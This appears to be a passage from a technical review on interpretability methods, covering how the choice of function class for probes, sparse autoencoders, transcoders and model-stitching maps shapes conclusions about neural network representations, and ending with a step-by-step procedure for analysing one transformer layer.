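A small network repeats the sequence from its state alone, so the state must contain the tokens. Csordás and colleagues found how they were stored by examining the gates, which control how much of each new token enters the state. In the large networks, different gates closed abruptly at different positions, while in the small ones all the gates closed gradually together, so each token entered the same coordinates at a smaller scale than the one before. They call this an onion representation.

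A toy version with three tokens, each +1 or −1, shows how it works. Let the state be the single number

$$h = x_1 + 0.4\,x_2 + 0.16\,x_3 .$$

For the sequence (+1, −1, −1), $h = 0.44$. The sign of $h$ gives the first token, +1, because the two later terms are too small to reverse it. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.56, so the second token is −1. Adding 0.4 leaves −0.16, so the third is −1 too.

The state therefore determines all three tokens. But as $h$ falls from highest to lowest, the second token goes + + − − + + − −, so no single threshold classifies more than 75% of the eight cases correctly. For the third token, the best threshold gets 62.5%. A linear method also cannot swap the second token alone, since all three share one direction.

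The edit in the last column of the table follows this scheme. To change the token at position $j$, it adds the difference between two learned token vectors, multiplied by a scale that depends on $j$. When the researchers no longer let the scale's decay be learned, accuracy dropped to 21%.

A general nonlinear probe would not have revealed this either. For networks with 64 coordinates, a linear probe was 1% accurate and an MLP probe 4%. A probe that reads the largest token, subtracts it and moves on to the next was 97% accurate. An MLP could in principle represent this procedure, but those in the experiment did not learn it.

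Csordás and colleagues tested whether linear swaps can work on small networks by training GRUs that did not receive their own previous output while repeating the sequence. Without that feedback, a network cannot remove stored tokens one at a time. At 64 coordinates, swapping pairs succeeded 95% of the time in these networks, and a linear probe reached 89%. The method could find linear subspaces in a network of that size, which makes its failure on the original networks much more informative.

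Editing by magnitude also works in the largest networks, where each token does have its own subspace. The researchers suggest that the edit's learned scales can imitate gates that close one after another, so its success there does not show that these networks use onion representations. It is also not known whether transformers use them, although the researchers suspect that the need to fit many features into few dimensions might produce something similar.

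### What a sparse autoencoder can pick out

Sparse autoencoders have no labels, so one might expect them to find whatever is there. They too are restricted classes. An encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of numbers $z$, called latents, most of which are zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$z = g(W^\top x + b_e), \qquad \hat x = Dz + b_d .$$

The columns of $D$ are the dictionary. Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2$ while keeping few latents active. The main types differ in $g$. ReLU sets negative values to zero, JumpReLU also sets small positive values to zero, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest values.

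In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out where each type of latent can be active, and therefore which concepts can have a dedicated latent. They also designed an encoder, SpaDE, which uses the activation's distances from learned points.

| Encoder | Where one latent is active | Concepts it suits | Active latents per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Linearly separable from the rest | Varies |
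| TopK | Where it ranks among the $k$ largest | Separated by angle, all of the same dimension | At most $k$ |
| SpaDE | Near its learned point, relative to the others | Separated by distance | Varies |

Suppose three concepts lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 along one direction. A ReLU latent that is active at 2 must also be active at 1 or 3, so no such latent can be active only for the middle concept. Yet a single latent equal to the distance reconstructs every activation exactly. Even exact reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that each concept has its own latent.

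Hindupur and colleagues tested latents on clusters of two-dimensional points and scored them by F1, which is 1 when a latent is active for every example of a concept and for nothing else. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a linearly separable cluster but at most 0.5 on one that was not. TopK, whose angular regions are more flexible, also did poorly on the second cluster, while SpaDE scored 1 on both.

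A second experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with the clusters' own dimensions ranging from 6 to 126. TopK explained more than 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension. The other encoders adjusted the number of active latents to each cluster. SpaDE also has weaknesses: it assumes that distance separates concepts, and it can split one concept into several special cases.

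A limited class can also miss curved features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) explains that standard sparse autoencoders capture a curve through a group of dictionary directions whose span contains it, so no single latent represents the curve. For example, if 20 dictionary directions are evenly spaced around a continuous circle and one latent is active at a time, the average squared error is only 0.8%. A researcher who inspected the latents separately would find 20 narrow features and might not notice the circle.

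Engels and colleagues got around this by grouping similar dictionary directions and looking at what each group reconstructs. They found the circles of days and months this way. When they ranked the 1,000 groups in GPT-2 by their scores for irreducibility, the circles for days, months and years of the twentieth century placed between 9th and 28th. Other high-scoring groups had no obvious interpretation.

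A restricted class can also miss structure when it contains the right answer. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model whose MLP outputs are, by construction, sparse combinations of a known dictionary. A sparse autoencoder could have that exact dictionary as its decoder, but it did worse on every measure than a transcoder, which has the same sparse form but learns to predict the MLP's output from its input. This gap held across sparsity levels and methods. The paper attributes it to the difference between reconstructing a representation and approximating a computation. Another possible cause is that a one-layer encoder cannot always compute the right latents from the output alone, even when the decoder is correct.

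### A linear bypass

Transcoders have a limitation that resembles that of low-rank maps. For any fixed set of $k$ active latents, the output is an affine function of the input with rank at most $k$. An MLP layer can apply a map of much higher rank. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, therefore added a linear path around the dictionary:

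$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2 .$$

A transcoder with this bypass is called a skip transcoder. In Pythia-160M, with 32 active latents, replacing an MLP layer's output with the skip transcoder's raised the model's loss by 0.73%, compared with 1.23% for the plain transcoder and 1.10% for a sparse autoencoder. In Gemma 2 2B, the increase was 0.53% for the skip transcoder and 1.60% for the sparse autoencoder. Another language model then wrote descriptions of the latents and used them to predict where each latent would be active. Its predictions were at least as accurate for skip transcoders as for plain ones, and more accurate than for sparse autoencoders.

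Paulo and colleagues believe the bypass keeps the dictionary from redundantly reproducing a linear map. But whatever the layer does linearly can now go through $W_{\text{skip}}$, which has no sparse features or descriptions. In some layers that may be most of the output, since affine maps alone explained more than 90% of the variance in several of the MLPs that Whipp tested. Anyone who reads only the latents could therefore miss a feature that the layer passes on linearly, because the bypass has absorbed it. Paulo and colleagues left the analysis of the bypass to future work and suggested starting with a singular value decomposition.

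### What a negative result permits one to say

A failed fit supports a claim only about the particular combination of function class, target, data and fitting method. For the Othello model, the claim that linear maps could not predict black and white across all moves is still true, but it was a mistake to conclude that the board had no simple linear representation.

How much a failure should change one's mind depends on how often the method would succeed if the feature were there. Call this rate $s$. If the feature had an even chance of being present beforehand, and the method never gives false positives, then

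$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{1-s}{2-s} .$$

For $s = 0.95$ this is about 5%, and for $s = 0.4$ it is 37.5%. Researchers rarely know $s$, but they can estimate it by running the same method on networks known to contain the structure, as Csordás and colleagues did with their altered GRUs. The estimate applies only to the kind of structure in those networks. The linear swaps that Csordás and colleagues used had a high $s$ for subspaces but nearly zero for onions.

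A property that a limited class misses is rarely absent from the network's activations altogether. Trying an unrestricted map next is uninformative, because such a map could recover any property that the text determines, even from a network with random weights. It is more useful to test whether a specified kind of decoder, such as the network's own later layers, can recover the property.

A network's behaviour can sometimes show that it contains information that a limited class of probes misses. A GRU that repeats nine tokens from its final state must hold them in that state in a form it can decode. The argument is weaker for the Othello model. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game the model often had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where their probes could read the full board. Correct legal moves alone therefore do not prove that a given layer contains the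 board.

If behaviour doesn't settle the question, a follow-up fit should change one thing at a time. Relabelling the target, or splitting the data by a second variable such as whose turn it is, tests whether the target was described correctly while keeping the function class the same. Adding outputs to a linear probe tests whether the feature needs more than one direction. If these fail, a small, specific addition to the probe is easier to interpret than a large MLP. For instance, a probe with one product of two weighted sums could predict the colour of an Othello disc. Its two weight vectors would probably have corresponded to ownership and turn, which the MLP's success did not reveal.

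Any such success still needs to be compared with an untrained network. If every follow-up fails, the property may be absent in the useful sense, or it may take a form that nobody has thought to test. The smallest GRUs did encode the tokens, even though two linear hypotheses had failed before anyone looked at the gates.

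## Ways to choose the class

Csordás and colleagues found the onion representation by studying how their networks' gates worked. Most researchers have to choose a function class without such a clue. They can base the choice on the study's purpose, the network's architecture, changes of coordinates that don't change the output, or pairs of networks already known to be alike.

### The purpose of the study

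Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, argue that the right class depends on the research goal. They also distinguish decoders, which predict a feature from the activations, from encoders, which predict the activations from a feature. The two can give very different results. Suppose an activation has 1,000 uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, and one of them equals a yes-or-no label. A linear decoder recovers the label perfectly, while an encoder given the label explains only 0.1% of the activation's variance.

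The next table gives their five goals and what each one calls for.

| Goal | Direction | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether the activations predict a feature at all | Decoder | No limit |
| Compare two sets of features as descriptions of the activations | Encoder | No limit, if the sets are about equally complex |
| Find activity to remove or change in an experiment | Either | No limit |
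| Find out whether later parts of the network could use a feature | Decoder | Similar to those later parts |
| Discover how the network arranges its features | Either | The class is itself the hypothesis |

The condition in the second row matters because a richer description nearly always fits better. A list of every letter in a sentence would predict activations better than grammatical labels do, but it would explain very little. The structural probe illustrates the last row, because its linear form was part of the claim Hewitt and Manning wanted to test.

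The advice in the third row now looks too permissive, given Sutter and colleagues' later results on flexible alignment maps. Ivanova and colleagues did note that nobody had shown systematically whether simpler probes find causally relevant features more often.

The purpose of a probe narrows the choice of class but seldom determines it. A simple class is preferable for discovering how a network arranges its features, but diagonal, orthogonal and low-rank maps can't be ranked on a common scale of simplicity. Researchers who want to know what later layers could use often choose a linear probe by custom. Ivanova and colleagues call this a reasonable proxy in many cases, but note that most transformations between layers in language models are nonlinear.

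### Copying the component that would use the information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* that a probe should have exactly the same form as the component whose access to information it measures. A linear probe meets this standard at a network's last layer, but elsewhere the principle requires other probes.

They applied it to syntax and attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that compare words with one another. A head multiplies each word's activation $r_i$ by two matrices, $K$ and $Q$, and turns the products into weights:

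$$\alpha_{ij} = (K r_i)^\top (Q r_j), \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\alpha_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{\alpha_{ij'}}} .$$

The probe uses the same formula with its own $K$ and $Q$, trained from random starting values. It gives a syntax tree $a$ a probability proportional to the product of the weights on its links:

$$q(a \mid r) = \frac{\prod_{(i,j) \in a} w_{ij}}{\sum_{a'} \prod_{(i,j) \in a'} w_{ij}} .$$

The sum runs over every possible tree, about $5 \times 10^{24}$ for a sentence of 20 words, but the matrix–tree theorem reduces it to a determinant. Training raises the probability of the correct trees and gives an estimate of usable information for the class of distributions that one head can produce.

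Using a deep network, Pimentel and colleagues estimated that an English sentence carries 31.2 bits of information about its tree on average. The attention-shaped probe extracted 28.0 bits from layer 7 of BERT, or 90%. It reached 89% in ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, and 82% in RoBERTa, but nowhere near as much in an untrained BERT. (If the deep network missed some of the information, the true percentages are lower.)

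Requiring $K = Q$ gives a smaller class, in which $\alpha_{ij} = \alpha_{ji}$ and the probe is close to the structural probe. This probe recovered only 23 bits. Such a class is too small for measuring what an attention head could use.

A head may be able to use information that the model's own heads do not use. When Pimentel and colleagues put the weights of BERT's heads into the formula for trees, none of the heads produced anything close to a syntax tree. Pimentel and colleagues point out that several heads may produce a tree jointly, but the probe cannot show this. The principle also leaves the choice of component to the researcher. An MLP layer takes weighted sums of the same activations and then applies a nonlinear function, so a probe shaped like an MLP layer would measure a different amount of information.

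### Changes of coordinates that leave the output alone

Two networks with identical outputs may use different coordinates inside. As explained earlier, under mild conditions the final activations of two such networks of equal width differ only by an invertible linear map. Lee and Kondor extend this to output layers with offsets. If the score of token $i$ is $\lambda_i^\top h + \beta_i$, one can add a vector $b$ to every activation, subtract $\lambda_i^\top b$ from $\beta_i$, and leave all the scores the same. The final activations of the two networks can therefore differ by an affine map,

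$$h_* = Ah + b, \qquad A \text{ invertible}.$$

They also prove an approximate version without offsets. If the scores of the two networks differ by $\varepsilon$ (root mean square), some linear map predicts the second network's final activations from the first's with an error of at most $\varepsilon/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of the second network's output matrix. This is consistent with the model pairs that Nielsen and colleagues constructed, because those pairs had nearly equal probabilities but their scores before the softmax could be far apart.

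Lee and Kondor conclude that a probe class should be stable under affine maps, meaning that if it contains $f(h)$, it also contains $f(Ah+b)$. Otherwise, a property could look readable in one network and unreadable in another that behaves identically. They also require the class to be shallow, which they define as a finite-dimensional linear space (all weighted sums of some finite list of functions). They prove that the only classes of continuous functions that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree and the class containing only the zero function. Degree 1 gives the ordinary affine probe.

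In one dimension, the two requirements together allow weighted sums of $1$, $x$ and $x^2$ but exclude multiples of $e^x$. The weighted sums are stable because $(ax+b)^2$ is again such a sum. Shifting $x$ only multiplies $e^x$ by a constant, since $e^{x+b} = e^b e^x$, but stretching $x$ produces $e^{2x}$, $e^{3x}$ and so on, and no finite list of functions has weighted sums that include them all.

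The general proof has four steps:

1. A space that is closed under shifts contains the differences $f(h + te) - f(h)$ for every direction $e$. A finite-dimensional space also contains its limits, so it contains the derivatives of its functions. (Averaging each function over small shifts shows that the functions are smooth enough to differentiate.)
2. Differentiation maps this finite-dimensional space into itself. Linear algebra then implies that every function in it is a sum of terms $p(h)\,e^{\mu^\top h}$, where $p$ is a polynomial and $\mu$ comes from a finite list of vectors. Complex values of $\mu$ cover sines and cosines.
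3. Stretching $h$ by a factor $t$ changes $\mu$ to $t\mu$. Any nonzero $\mu$ would produce infinitely many different vectors, so only $\mu = 0$ is possible, and every function is a polynomial.
4. Let $\ell$ be the highest degree that occurs. Stretching the coordinates separately isolates a single term such as $x_1^2x_2$, and mixing the coordinates turns it into every other term of degree $\ell$. Differentiating gives all the lower degrees.

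Lee and Kondor tested a quadratic probe restricted to 50 products of raw coordinates. When they changed the coordinates but kept the same 50 products, the probe's $R^2$ fell to −18. An unrestricted quadratic probe, rewritten for the new coordinates without retraining, gave the same predictions as before to within rounding error.

Lee and Kondor tested whether probes could detect if a subject and a verb agree in number. They trained 30 linear probes on each of the two words and combined the 60 scores. In three Pythia models, a linear combination reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.76. Adding the single product mentioned earlier raised this by 16.8 to 20.0 points, to between 0.90 and 0.96. Allowing all products of the 60 scores gave only 0.82 to 0.87. It reached at least 0.995 on the training data, so it was overfitting.

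This result shows the value of limiting the number of products, but it reveals little about how the models handle agreement. Whether two words match in number is a product of two signs, so a linear combination was bound to do poorly. The subject and verb in each pair also came from different sentences, so the models never processed them together and the probe had to make the whole comparison.

Relaxing the theorem's requirements allows other classes. An MLP with a fixed number of hidden units is also stable under affine maps, because $W_1(Ah+b)+b_1$ has the same form as $W_1h+b_1$. The only requirement it fails is being a linear space, since the sum of two such networks needs twice as many hidden units. Being a linear space does not keep a class small. At $d = 4{,}096$, the space of quadratic probes with one output has 8.4 million dimensions, while an MLP with 64 hidden units and one output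 has about 262,000 parameters. If the output layer has no offsets, the class does not have to be stable under shifts, so other spaces also qualify, such as quadratics with no linear terms.

### When coordinates or distances matter

The same test counts against diagonal and orthogonal maps. Rotating a layer's coordinates generally makes a diagonal map non-diagonal, and stretching a coordinate makes an orthogonal map non-orthogonal. A researcher who uses either class needs a reason to think the network's own coordinates or distances are special. The theorem about equal outputs gives no such reason, but it covers only the last layer, and Lee and Kondor say that middle layers may obey other symmetries.

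Normalisation supplies a reason for distances. Llama models, for instance, divide each activation by its root mean square before a layer reads it:

$$N(h) = \sqrt d\; \frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

The normalization $N$ satisfies $N(Qh) = Q\,N(h)$ for any rotation $Q$, so the surrounding matrices can compensate for a rotation of the residual stream. A stretch changes $\lVert h\rVert$ by an amount that depends on the direction of $h$, and no fixed matrix can undo that. In a model with this normalization, a probe class therefore need only be stable under rotations. Orthogonal maps meet this weaker requirement, and so does a probe that uses the length of the activation.

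Coordinates matter in an MLP because its activation function acts on each neuron separately, so mixing the neurons before applying it gives a different result from mixing them afterwards. This argument applies less directly to the residual stream, which has no activation function of its own. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) also cites direct evidence from Khosla and Williams, who found that individual neurons respond to inputs more similarly across separately trained networks than free mixing of the neurons would allow.

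### Mapping like onto like

Thobani and colleagues propose choosing the class by experiment. They compare artificial networks with brains, and brains differ from one animal to the next. If matching the visual areas of two mice requires a certain kind of map, then matching a model to a mouse brain should use the same kind of map and no more flexible one. The *inter-animal transform class* is the smallest set of functions that maps responses between members of a population as accurately as possible.

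A good class should succeed between the same area in two animals and fail between different areas. The authors measure this specificity with the silhouette score. For one set of responses,

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

where $a$ is the average dissimilarity to the same area in other animals, and $b$ is the average dissimilarity to all other areas.

In this invented example, a class of intermediate flexibility scores higher than a very strict or very flexible one. The very strict class fits almost nothing, so it might give $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.9$, which makes $s = 0.22$. The very flexible class might fit everything, with $a = 0.15$ and $b = 0.25$, which makes $s = 0.40$. The intermediate class, with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.5$, has $s = 0.60$.

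They first studied image networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Linear regression predicted one network's activations from another's only moderately well in the middle layers. But the values just before the activation function were close to linearly related at every layer. The linear relationship weakened after each activation function and recovered before the next one. The paper calls this a zippering effect.

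The activation function here was the softplus, $s(u) = \log(1 + e^u)$, which can turn a linear relation between neurons' inputs into a nonlinear relation between their outputs. Suppose that a neuron's input in network B is always the negative of the matching neuron's input in network A. When A's input is −3, 0 and 3, A's output is 0.05, 0.69 and 3.05, and B's output is 3.05, 0.69 and 0.05. A straight line through the two end points predicts an output of 2.40 for B when the input is 0, but the true value is 0.69.

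The *zippering transform* therefore undoes the activation function, applies a linear map, and applies the function again:

$$T(z) = s\big(A\, s^{-1}(z) + c\big), \qquad s^{-1}(z) = \log(e^z - 1).$$

It predicted activations much better than linear regression did, and about as well as a seven-layer MLP trained on a million examples. It also had the highest specificity of the methods that map one network's activations to another's. Soft matching, which pairs individual neurons as far as possible, did worse on both measures. The MLP made different layers look more alike, and its specificity was only slightly better than linear regression's.

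The activation function of real brains is unknown, so the researchers had to approximate it. They used recordings from six brain areas in 31 mice that watched 118 visual stimuli. The approximate zippering transform predicted responses best, followed by linear regression and then soft matching, which also had the lowest specificity. In human brain scans made while people viewed 1,000 images, ridge regression did best, soft matching did worst, and regressions limited to a few weights fell in between. The scans may be too coarse to reveal the activation function.

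All three populations provide evidence against strict classes, but only the simulated networks provide evidence against flexible ones. Thobani and colleagues could not test an MLP on the human data because they had only 1,000 images.

Unlike the others, this criterion can reject a class for being too strict as well as for being too flexible. But it requires knowing beforehand which responses belong together, and in a language model it is only an assumption that layer 12 does the same job in two training runs. "Smallest" also has no clear meaning when neither of two classes contains the other, as with diagonal and orthogonal maps. Taken literally, the definition puts accuracy first, so a huge class that predicts very slightly better would beat a small one. In practice, a researcher has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller class. Thobani and colleagues compared a handful of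 familiar classes instead of searching for the smallest.

### Joining two networks

*Model stitching* also maps one network's activations to another's, but it judges the map by how accurately the combined network classifies. The researcher trains a simple map from the early layers of one network, the sender, to the later layers of another, the receiver, while keeping both networks frozen. If the combination classifies as accurately as the receiver did alone, researchers have often concluded that the two networks represent similar information.

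Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that this conclusion can be wrong. They trained two networks on images of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. One learned to classify by shape because its images had random colours, and the other learned to classify by colour because its images had random digits. On images where colour and digit always agreed, a linear stitch from the colour network to the shape network was at least as accurate as the shape network alone, at all five layers they tested.

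The colour network might have passed on information about the digits' shapes, so Smith and colleagues used one trained on plain patches of colour instead. They stitched it into a classifier of grey digits that was 99.0% accurate on its own images. The stitched network reached 100% accuracy on the plain patches, where each colour stood for a digit. Stitching also worked when they replaced the colour network with ten random vectors, one for each class, plus noise.

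This is possible because a linear map can send the centres of ten groups of activations to any ten points, including typical activations for the digits 0 to 9, if the centres are linearly independent. The groups need to be distinct and fairly tight, but they don't need to have anything to do with digits. The parasite features in language models arise in a similar way.

These experiments restricted the class of maps, but the target was too easy. A map only had to lead to the correct one of ten labels, whereas the receiver's full activations also encode how one 7 differs from another. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez and colleagues had already reported unexpected behaviour in small image networks. According to Smith and colleagues' description of that work, stitches from late layers to much earlier ones could be highly accurate.

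One control is to stitch from a network with random weights. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests this as a measure of how much the stitch itself has learned. This control would probably have raised doubts about the coloured digits, since random layers tend to preserve something as simple as colour.

Mapping in both directions is another partial remedy. One direction is not enough because, for example, a layer's output is easy to compute from its input, but the input may be impossible to recover from the output. Almudévar and Ortega score a pair of representations by the worse of the two directions. In their experiments, the two directions often gave quite different scores.

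Thobani and colleagues found the second direction useful for comparing models of human vision. Predicting brain responses from the models barely separated them. Predicting the models from brain responses did, and it favoured networks trained to place similar neurons near each other. Features that exist only in a model do no harm when one predicts the brain, but they are hard to predict from it. (Recording only some of a brain's neurons could have a similar effect, as the authors acknowledge.)

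Two-way stitching with labels as the target would not have exposed the colour network. When colour and digit always agree, each network has complete information about the label, so a stitch would probably succeed in either direction. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, designed a test for such cases. For each training image $x$, they start from random noise and adjust it until the sender gives it almost the same activation as $x$. They then train the stitch on these images, with the receiver's own response to each image as the target.

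If the two networks rely on the same cues, the receiver also responds to the artificial image much as it does to $x$, and the stitch learns a map that works on real images. If the sender relies on colour and the receiver on shape, the receiver's response to the artificial image bears little relation to its response to $x$, and the stitch fails.

In one experiment, the sender had learned to classify photographs by a coloured pixel that revealed the label, and the receiver had learned from ordinary photographs. Under standard stitching, the two networks appeared highly similar in deep layers, even when the stitch was trained to match the receiver's activations instead of the label. With the artificial images, similarity quickly dropped to chance. The method also greatly reduced the stitch's use of cues that neither network had seen in training.

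Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they note that there is no independent measure of similarity to check the results against. Networks that differed only in their random seed scored lower when compared with each other than a network compared with itself, so the test may penalise accidental differences in how networks respond to artificial images. It would be harder to apply to text, because words cannot be changed gradually as pixels can.

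A narrower map can also make a comparison more informative. Lee and Kondor moved 11 safety probes from one language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to another, Mistral-7B, by aligning only the directions that the probes respond to. They used no labels for the second model. On five main concepts, the probes' AUROC in Mistral was between 0.67 and 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.63 for a model with random weights.

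A further test used eight probes and a detector for privacy violations that was not among them. An unrestricted linear map between the full activations transferred the detector with an AUROC of 0.93, while the narrow map reached only 0.68. The narrow map's failure is a useful warning because it shows that the eight probes did not cover the concept.

### A procedure for one transformer layer

The four criteria and the earlier findings about layers suggest a procedure for a single block. Suppose a researcher wants to know how far a token's own activation $h$ determines the update $u = h' - h$ that the block adds to it, in a model with $d = 4{,}096$.

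1. **Choose a score on which copying earns nothing.** A suitable one is
$$S(T) = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert h'_i - T(h_i)\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert u_i - \bar u\rVert^2}.$$
A map that copies the activation and adds the average $\bar u$ scores about 0, and a perfect map scores 1. Every class can use this scale, including orthogonal maps, which have to predict $h'$ directly.

2. **Collect enough tokens and hold out whole texts.** Tokens from one text resemble each other, so splitting a text between fitting and testing makes the test too easy. For an unrestricted linear map with Gaussian inputs and independent noise, fitting on $n$ tokens multiplies the unexplained variance on new tokens by about $1 + d/(n-d-1)$. This doubles it at 8,192 tokens but adds only 9% at 50,000.

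3. **Fit several classes chosen in advance.** A reasonable list for predicting $u$ is diagonal maps, rank-64 maps, diagonal plus rank-64 maps, all linear maps, linear maps plus 16 products, and linear maps plus a small MLP. A scaled rotation can predict $h'$. The block reads normalised activations, so it is worth fitting each class to $N(h)$ as well, which adds a nonlinear step without adding parameters. Refitting the diagonal map after a random rotation tests whether the coordinates matter.

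4. **Score the median coordinate too.** A few very large coordinates can dominate $S$.

5. **Repeat the fits with random weights.** An untrained copy of the model shows what the architecture alone produces. Shuffling the weights within each matrix of this one block is a sharper test, because the block's inputs stay the same.

6. **Shuffle the targets.** If each token receives the $u$ of a random other token, the held-out score should be zero or slightly negative, and anything higher points to an error in the code. Shuffling only among occurrences of the same word shows how much the word alone predicts.

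7. **Replace the block in the running model.** Let $D_T$ be the KL divergence in the output when $T(h)$ replaces $h'$, and $D_0$ the divergence when $h + \bar u$ does. The map recovers a share $1 - D_T/D_0$ of the block's effect. Random errors of the same length, drawn with the covariance of real activations, show whether the direction of the remainder matters.

8. **Repeat everything on a second training run of the same model.** This is the closest thing to a known equal.

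The next table lists patterns that could result, what each one probably means, and a follow-up that would test it.

| Result | Probable meaning | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| The diagonal map fits as well as any linear map, but does much worse after a random rotation | The block mainly rescales single coordinates | Leave out the largest coordinates |
| Rank 64 fits as well as any linear map | What the block adds depends on few directions | Check how much input variance those directions hold |
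| Only the full linear class fits well, and nonlinear classes do no better | The predictable part is close to linear but spread over many directions | Raise the rank step by step |
| Products or an MLP improve the held-out score | The block does something nonlinear to the token's own activation | See whether $N(h)$ gives a linear map the same gain |
| A flexible class wins only on the data used for fitting | It has memorised the data | Add texts or a stronger penalty |
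| No class fits well | The block adds information from other tokens, or computes something outside all the classes | Give the maps the output of the block's attention layer |
| The block with shuffled weights gives similar scores | The fit reflects the inputs and architecture, not what the block learned | Compare the fitted maps themselves |
| Targets shuffled within each word score almost as well | The map mostly predicts an average for each word | Subtract that average and refit |
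| $S$ is high but the map recovers little of the block's effect | Directions with little variance matter to the output | Fit the map to the output instead |
| $S$ is low but the map recovers most of the effect | Later layers mostly ignore the remainder | Repeat on other kinds of text |
| Two training runs rank the classes differently | The finding may be an accident of one run | Test more runs |

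A single study would usually show several of these patterns at once. Suppose the score is 0.05 for diagonal maps, 0.48 for rank 64, 0.60 for all linear maps and 0.62 with an MLP added. Suppose also that targets shuffled within each word score 0.45, the block with shuffled weights scores 0.20, and the linear map recovers half of the block's effect on the output. About three quarters of the 0.60 comes from the identity of the word, which leaves roughly 0.15 for anything the linear map takes from context, so calling the block 60% linear would be misleading. The MLP's extra 0.02 could be noise unless it appears in both training runs. The half of the effect that the linear map does not recover could come from other tokens or from a nonlinear step that the MLP failed to learn, so the researcher should next give the maps the output of the attention layer.
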